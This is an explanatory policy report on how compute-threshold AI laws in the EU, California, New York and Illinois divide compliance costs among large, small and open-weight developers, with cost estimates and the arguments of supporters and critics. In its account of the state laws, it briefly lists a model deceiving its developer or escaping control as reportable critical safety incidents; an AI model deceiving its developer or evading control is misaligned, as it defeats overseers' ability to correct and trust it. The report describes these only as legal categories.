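# How compute-threshold regulation affects large, small and open-weight AI developers

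## What compute thresholds are and what laws attach to them

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that regulate AI developers according to how much computation went into training their models. Each law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which its duties apply. The duties concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. These duties range from publishing a short description of a new model to testing it, securing it against theft and paying an outside auditor.

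Training at the largest scale is expensive, so a high compute threshold should mostly cover rich developers, as lawmakers have usually intended. Developers, economists and campaigners disagree about whether it does, and about whether the developers it covers end up worse or better off than their rivals.

### Counting training compute

A developer trains a model by using arithmetic operations to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). The totals are so large that laws state them as powers of ten. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10^25.

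A developer can calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

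The other way starts from the design of the model. For the standard architecture behind language models, the main training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the US threshold. The formula omits any training after the main run, so it gives a low estimate.

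*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same wording. The European count is somewhat wider. The relevant recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation. So in Europe, a developer that uses one model to write training material for another has a reason to count that computation, which the state laws do not mention explicitly.

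### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is their main concern. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer that knows its planned model size and data, or its chip budget, can use the calculations above to estimate compute before training starts. The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, presents 10^25 FLOP as a way to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made at the time.

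SB 53 is more explicit about what makes a good trigger. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because chip counts and running times are in the developer's records and outsiders have to estimate them.

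The American threshold of 10^26 operations predates the state laws that use it. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The reports were to cover the training, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no federal statute had established the reporting threshold. All three state laws use the same figure and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations".

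### Developers and distributional effects

In this report, an incumbent is a developer that already sells models trained near the largest current scale and has large revenue or a rich parent company. A smaller developer has far less revenue and capital, but its models may still cross a threshold. For example, a start-up may raise enough from investors to rent the chips for a very large training run years before it has sales to match.

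Companies of every size release open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify it. Publication also allows for downstream modifiers, who fine-tune or otherwise change a model that another developer trained.

A law's distributional effect is how it divides costs and advantages among all these developers: who pays to comply, who is exempt, and who gains on rivals. Suppose a rule imposes a fixed compliance cost of $2 million a year on every covered developer, whatever its size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.01% of it and one with $20 million pays 10%, so the larger developer gains on the smaller one even though both lose money. If the rule exempts the small developer, the effect reverses, but the small developer's advantage is slight because $2 million matters little to a company with $20 billion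 in revenue.

The exemptions therefore matter a great deal. A legislature can write them by setting a higher compute cutoff or by adding a company-size test, which uses a measure such as annual revenue or research spending to decide which duties a developer above the compute threshold must meet. Unlike the European Union, the three states have such a test.

| Law | Trigger | Duties by tier | Maximum penalties | Relief for small firms |
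|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026) | About 10^23 FLOP: indicative line for a general-purpose model. Above 10^25 FLOP: presumption of systemic risk | General-purpose: technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No revenue test. Open-source models below systemic risk escape the documentation duties |
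| California SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Above 10^26 FLOP, later fine-tuning included. Large developer: also above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: also a public safety framework, risk-assessment summaries, regular reports on internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Lighter tier at or below $500 million |
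| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also framework, summaries and internal-use reports, disclosure statement every two years, share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Large developers only | Lighter tier at or below $500 million; exemption for academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities |
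| Illinois SB 315 (disclosure statement and fee from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028) | Same as California | All: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection. Large: also framework, summaries and internal-use reports, yearly disclosure statement, fee, annual independent audit | Same as New York | Lighter tier at or below $500 million |

### The European Union's two lines

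The lower European threshold is used to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose, which in the Act means that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives no number for this, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The threshold is only indicative, so a narrow model above it may fall outside the rules and a versatile one below it may fall inside. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

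The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider above that threshold, including technical documentation and a public summary of training content. A provider outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it. Small companies get no general exemption. Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if their licence allows free use, modification and distribution and the weights are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

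The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets the upper threshold. A general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The open-source exemption does not apply to models in this class. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would; assess and mitigate risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines it runs on.

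The 10^25 threshold is a presumption, so a provider can contest it, but the terms favour the Commission. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model is weaker than the compute suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end on the day the provider is told. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider with a large but mediocre model therefore has to prepare a case and, while it waits, either comply or risk being in breach. This is likely to be easier for an incumbent with a legal department than for a start-up.

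The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. A small developer that got unusually good results from little compute could therefore be in scope. Developers who modify an existing model have more protection, because the Commission treats them as providers only if their changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

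The lack of a size test shows most clearly in the fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover. Below that, the ceiling stays at €15 million however small the company is, which is 75% of a year's sales for a provider with €20 million in turnover. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets a fine, and it might never come close to the maximum for a company of that size. But small providers depend on the Commission's discretion for this protection, whereas the state laws write it into the statute.

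The Commission has been able to levy these fines since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information or access to a model, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it starts with technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. The same page reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to show compliance.

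Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a threshold review among the Commission's plans for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text keeps the threshold at 10^25.

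### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois then built on SB 53's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model across the three states. In their shared vocabulary, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a "frontier developer" is whoever trains one, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

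Three features of that revenue test affect who ends up where:

- It counts affiliates, so a small lab that a wealthy company controls is a large developer.
- It counts all revenue, from AI or anything else.
- It ignores capital. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars and sells $100 million of services a year stays in the lighter tier.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has modest duties. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report giving its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers commonly publish most of this in model cards already, and a model card satisfies the requirement. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents are limited to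 events such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The laws provide few ways to enforce these duties. In all three, the civil-penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a state attorney general cannot use it against a smaller one that publishes nothing. The main exception is in California, where an employee responsible for safety can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover attorney's fees. The legislature explains the lighter treatment of smaller developers in its findings, where it writes of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and calls for new legislation.

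Large frontier developers have the most duties. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months unless it sets another schedule. California also requires it to run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns.

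None of the three laws treats open-weight models separately. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The security duty covers only unreleased weights.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally identified large developers by compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Under the revenue test, developers with large models but low revenue no longer count as large developers. Hochul had objected that the original bill was too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for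 Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

New York went further than California in one respect. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must cover the office's costs in "pro rata shares", which the statute does not define. If the department divides the costs equally, a developer with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as one with $60 billion. If it divides them by revenue, the smaller developer will pay one-hundredth as much as the larger. Either way, each developer will pay more if there are fewer in the large tier.

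Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), highlights the law's annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the independent evaluator (the outside body that audits or tests a developer) must have expertise in frontier-model safety. The evaluator and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The evaluator sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only large frontier developers need an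 audit, so the most expensive single requirement in the state laws probably falls entirely on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

To reduce duplicate work, all three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

### Three zones

Put together, the compute line and the revenue test divide developers into three zones under the state laws.

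Below 10^26 FLOP, a developer has no duties under the state compute-threshold laws, so a company with $100 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is treated the same as a university lab. The company may still have the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. This is true wherever it is based, because the AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. Below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk, the EU duties are limited to paperwork, which for a free and open-source model means a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

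The second zone covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have revenue of $500 million or less. The state laws require them to publish a short report and give notice of rare, serious incidents, but set no civil penalties for failing to do so. The zone exists only in American law, so a developer in it that also sells in Europe has the same systemic-risk duties there as the largest incumbent, and a higher maximum fine relative to its size. European law is likely to matter most to such a company.

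Developers above both lines must keep a framework, file regular reports, pay the regulators' costs in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, hire an auditor. A developer can join this group without training a new model. Once its revenue for a calendar year passes $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on the following 1 January, and Illinois gives it 90 days from that date before the audit requirement begins.

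## The case that compute thresholds spare small developers

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that they are the lightest way to regulate advanced AI for small firms, because small firms mostly fall outside them. The argument has five steps:

- Training a model at the largest scale costs a great deal of money.
- A threshold set high enough therefore reaches only well-funded developers.
- Developers below the threshold owe nothing.
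- Compute is cheap to measure, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine, and decide what to restrict once they have the results.
- Lawmakers can raise the threshold if it starts to reach developers or models that they did not mean to cover.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, sets out most of this reasoning. One advantage it lists for compute is "cost-tracking": a run with ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so a high threshold lets regulators concentrate on the best-resourced developers without unduly burdening start-ups, small businesses or academic researchers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues), makes the same case and adds that a developer's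 spending on compute indicates its capacity to comply. Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. In 2025 California's legislature gave a similar reason for its lighter tier, which New York and Illinois copied in 2026.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only a first filter, because compute is a crude proxy for danger. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with its risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. They conclude that crossing the threshold should trigger only cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and that costlier requirements should mostly depend on the test results. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

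Supporters of compute thresholds mainly compare them with judging every model by its capabilities. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that this alternative would require expensive tests on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk. It would therefore entrench the largest companies, because only they could afford the tests. Transformer expected only a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to have to comply with a threshold that slowly rises.

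Capability tests would also give a small developer less warning than a compute estimate does. Pistillo and colleagues add that the field has no standard method for these tests, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the law covers a model.

This comparison is persuasive against testing every developer, but less so against using a different cutoff, such as revenue, because that would also exempt most small developers from testing.

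### What 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cost

The cost of a training run's chip time depends on how much useful computation a chip performs each second and on the price of renting it for an hour. Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

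A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that, about $14 million.

Heim and Koessler's estimates are half as large: $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. They assumed a similar price, $1.80 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip, and called that price rather optimistic. Most of the difference comes from chip speed. Their total implies about 7 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or roughly 70% of the chip's peak, while the calculation above uses about 40%.

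H100 rental prices have also risen. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of chip time, put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026 in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53. The table keeps the speed at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and changes only the price.

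| Price basis | Per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $12 million | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $16 million | $163 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $19 million | $190 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $25 million | $245 million |

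The transaction price is probably the better guide for a large run, because SemiAnalysis reports that most chip rental happens under negotiated contracts, which rarely appear in public price lists.

Renting newer chips may not make the run any cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's newer B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, about 3.5 times the H100's October transaction price. A B200 would therefore have to do about 3.5 times as much useful work per hour to match the H100's cost per FLOP. The ratio is rough because the two prices come from different measures and weeks. Still, demand for newer chips has been strong. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that B200 rents had risen 120% since January, against 35% for the H100.

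A developer also has to get enough chips. Finishing a 10^26 run in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s at the assumed speed. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

The conversion leaves out staff, data, failed runs and earlier experiments. These can cost more than the final run. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, which comes to about $29 million at $2 a chip-hour. They also cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. OpenAI's use of older chips probably explains part of the gap, but the total cost is still likely to be several times the rental cost of the final run.

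The evidence that large runs are expensive supports the case fairly well at the American threshold, because few small firms can spend $190 million on chip time and then more on everything else. The case is weaker at the European thresholds. A start-up could pay for 10^25 FLOP, at around $19 million, out of a single good funding round. At 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, chip time costs about $190,000, so that threshold barely separates rich developers from poor ones.

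### Competing from just under the threshold

Developers below the threshold can have an advantage over rivals above it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another uses 1.1 × 10^26. At the October transaction price, they spend about $171 million and $209 million on chip time, and their models are probably similar. If both have more than $500 million in revenue, only the second must meet all of the state laws' duties, from the safety framework to the Illinois audit. The first saves the money and staff time these duties take, faces none of the penalties, and does not have to show competitors how it manages risk.

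Supporters of compute thresholds see the exemption for developers below the line as a benefit, since those developers are usually the ones trying to catch up. The size of the benefit depends on what their rivals above the line have to do, and it is very small if those rivals are in the lighter tier.

The exemption could also lead a developer to train a smaller model than it otherwise would. Heim and Koessler think this is mostly self-limiting, because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model. That seems right for a developer planning 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have to cut its compute by four-fifths. But a developer planning 1.05 × 10^26 could trim 5% and lose very little. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company might also train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. They report a proposal to monitor compute use below the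 threshold to catch such methods.

In response to worries about evasion, Transformer argues that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, since it would have a good chance of eventually getting caught. This is a decent answer to concerns about secret training runs, but it does not apply to trimming a run to stay under the threshold, which is legal and requires no lying.

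Supporters disagree about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that developers fine-tune models so often that measuring every version would be extremely burdensome and would bring many more firms under the rules. But they also cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, while usually using only about 1% of the original amount. A developer just under the threshold could therefore improve its model a lot while barely adding to its total. After OpenAI's o1 model raised the possibility that training compute might matter less than before, Transformer was willing to count reinforcement learning as well. The three state laws count both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which makes the threshold harder to avoid but gives small developers more to track.

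### Dangerous small models

A developer exempt from a compute threshold can still build a dangerous model. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave this as one reason for rejecting California's earlier bill, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

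Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little compute could be dangerous. They argue that the threshold should be one rule among many, and that most AI requirements should not depend on compute. Rules on particular uses, such as hiring or education, would apply to small models too, as would copyright, tort and criminal law. This meets Newsom's concern only if lawmakers pass and enforce those other rules.

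Transformer answers that the most worrying capabilities, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, are likely to appear first in the models with the most compute, so regulators who test those models will get early warning. This is plausible for general-purpose models, but Transformer deliberately leaves aside what to do later, when better methods let smaller models do the same things. By then, the threshold might exempt the developers Newsom had in mind.

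Compute thresholds are harder to apply to specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit biological design tools, which predict things like the structure of proteins. Data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose models. They also need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Since 10^23 operations cost $190,000, these would include university labs. A legislature therefore cannot use a single compute threshold both to catch dangerous small models and to spare small developers. Supporters of a high threshold choose to spare small developers and leave small models to other rules.

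Newsom's alternative was to consider how people use a system. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi, a commentator who supported the bill, replies that restricting use comes too late once a developer has built an unsafe model, because nobody can enforce the restrictions on users or on the system itself. Newsom later accepted a compute threshold when he signed SB 53.

### Developers with large models and little revenue

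A developer that spends heavily on chips is not necessarily rich, since a start-up can cross a threshold on its investors' money. In Heim and Koessler's data, the only model available in the EU as of July 2024 that had officially been reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP was Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI. Their figures for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were only estimates.

Supporters can reply that a company that can pay for such a training run can also pay for some testing and reporting. This is fairly convincing at 10^26 FLOP, where even $2 million in compliance costs would add only about 1% to the cost of the chip time. At 10^25 FLOP, the same $2 million would add more than 10%, and the developer would have to pay it again every year if the duties recurred.

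Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding a second test, such as the cost of compute, and cite SB 1047's $100 million condition as an example. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a 10^26 run costs less than $100 million only if chips rent for under about $1.44 an hour, so the condition would have made no difference at 2026 prices. If compute became much cheaper, the condition would keep exempting developers who reached 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million. It would not help a start-up that had raised and spent $190 million. The state laws address that case through their revenue test, which implies that compute alone does not identify small developers well enough.

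### Raising the threshold

The argument also relies on lawmakers adjusting the threshold. Transformer proposed setting it initially between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if none proved dangerous. Each increase would exempt developers whose models had turned out to be harmless.

Heim and Koessler expect that thresholds will need to change, but they see reasons both to lower and to raise them. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less compute, so regulators who want to keep covering those capabilities should lower the threshold. But better methods and cheaper chips also let more start-ups and academics train large models, so regulators who want to spare them should raise it. Heim and Koessler point out that raising it to spare these developers means accepting more risk to society.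 They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying a factor of ten below the largest model in existence. This would protect small developers without a new decision by regulators, though Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override it.

None of the current laws adjusts its threshold automatically. Until someone changes the threshold, a developer that exceeds it has to comply, even if the lawmakers who set it would have considered that developer small.

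## The case that compute thresholds favour large incumbents

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a law aimed at incumbents can still help them, because complying with the same duties takes a larger share of a smaller rival's budget. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former adviser on AI, has made this case repeatedly. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping a rule or regulator to serve the firms it governs.

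A year later, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, Sacks objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

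EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks argued again on 30 November that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. The article puts the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. At October's transaction price for an H100 chip, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.9 billion in chip time, while a run at the threshold costs about $19 million.

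### Fixed costs and revenue

Sacks's point about absorbing costs is a matter of division. If F is a developer's fixed compliance cost for a year and R is its revenue for that year, then:

Burden = F / R

Some compliance costs, such as monitoring users for misuse, do grow with the firm. If those costs come to v for each dollar of revenue, the total burden per dollar is F/R + v, and only F/R shrinks as the firm grows. The cost of writing a safety framework belongs in F, because the work is about the same for ten thousand customers as for ten million.

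F/R is a poor measure for start-ups with almost no revenue. A better one is how long their money lasts. A start-up with $100 million in the bank that spends $50 million a year can run for 24 months. If F is $2 million a year (an assumption, not an estimate), it can run for about 23. But if a rule delays its next model by three months, the start-up spends $12.5 million while it waits, so delay could hurt it much more than paperwork.

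A company-size test limits the burden as a share of revenue. If the duties begin only at $500 million in revenue, an F of $2 million a year is at most 0.4% of a covered firm's revenue, and F would have to reach $50 million a year before any covered firm paid 10%. So Sacks's argument is much stronger against a law with no size test, and its force against Anthropic's bill depends largely on whether the bill has one.

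### Who Anthropic's proposal would cover

Anthropic (2026) set out the ideas behind the bill in its Advanced AI Framework, which it published in June. The framework covers a developer only if it meets two conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

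It is less clear whether the bill keeps the second condition, the size test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the test to the framework without mentioning whether it is also in the bill. Some indirect evidence suggests that it is. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. In a post quoted by the commentator thezvi, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and a critic of the bill, also wrote that it closely matches the framework. Sacks's word "eventually" fits either reading, since start-ups could come under the bill by training larger models or by growing past the size test.

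The table shows what four hypothetical developers would owe with and without the size test, compared with existing law.

| Developer | Anthropic's framework | Same duties, no size test | State laws | EU AI Act, if it sells there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million AI revenue, $200 million AI research spending | Nothing | All duties | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million AI revenue, $600 million AI research spending | Nothing | All duties | Transparency and incident reports | Systemic-risk duties |
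| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million AI revenue, $1.2 billion AI research spending | All duties | All duties | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million AI revenue, $500 million AI research spending | All duties | All duties | Nothing | Systemic-risk duties |

"All duties" is a long list. Under the framework, a covered developer must:

- test its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
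- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify every year that it has complied;
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) when it releases a materially more capable or less protected model;
- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days;
- engage an independent evaluator and give it access to its most capable models;
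- run a security programme against outside and inside threats, with regular penetration tests;
- give employees and contractors an anonymous channel for safety concerns.

Baker Botts describes most of these duties in the bill too, including testing, safety plans, public reports on new models and incident reports to the Commerce Department.

The size test would exempt a typical start-up above 10^25 FLOP from all of these duties. The start-up wouldn't owe even a short transparency report like the one the three states require above 10^26, because the framework has no lighter tier. Without the size test, it would owe everything after spending about $19 million on chip time, and Sacks would have a strong case. His objection already fits European law, which uses the same 10^25 threshold and has no revenue test.

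The $1 billion spending condition covers some companies with low revenue, which the state laws put in their lighter tier. But $1 billion would pay for the chip time of about five runs of 10^26 FLOP, so these companies are small only in sales. The revenue condition favours established companies from other industries because it counts only income from AI. A large bank that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations as long as it earned and spent modest amounts on AI.

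The rule's scope could also widen. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a threshold could cover developers that the size test now exempts, so start-ups have some reason to worry about later versions of the rule.

Other federal proposals set higher thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to the newsletter amuse on X, which is critical of the bill, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits, and only very large developers would also have to hire licensed organisations for ongoing assessment. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion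 on AI development over the past 36 months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which includes a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, so developers below that threshold would fall outside the category.

### Duties that arrive with growth

A size test protects a start-up until it grows, so the costs arrive at about the time it starts to take customers from incumbents. Suppose a developer has $490 million in AI revenue and could reach $510 million. At a 20% profit margin, the extra sales would add $4 million a year in profit. If crossing the revenue threshold costs $2 million a year, the developer loses half of that gain. If it costs $5 million, the growth is unprofitable and the developer may prefer to stay small.

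The effect is much weaker for a firm that grows fast. A developer whose revenue goes from $400 million to $800 million in a year gains $80 million in profit at the same margin, and $2 million is 2.5% of that. Successful AI companies have often grown this fast, so the effect probably matters mostly for slower-growing firms near the line.

Timing may be a bigger problem than the yearly cost. An incumbent can build its compliance team over several years before the law exists, while a newcomer has to build one quickly. Illinois gives a developer that newly qualifies as large 90 days before its audit duty begins. Anthropic's framework gives developers six months from the law's enactment to engage an evaluator, with no grace period for those that qualify later. Congress could easily fix this by starting the six months when a developer first qualifies.

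### Waiting for an evaluator

A start-up with enough money to hire an evaluator may still have to wait for one. An evaluator must be expert in frontier models, able to handle confidential material securely and independent of the developer, and few organisations meet all three requirements. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

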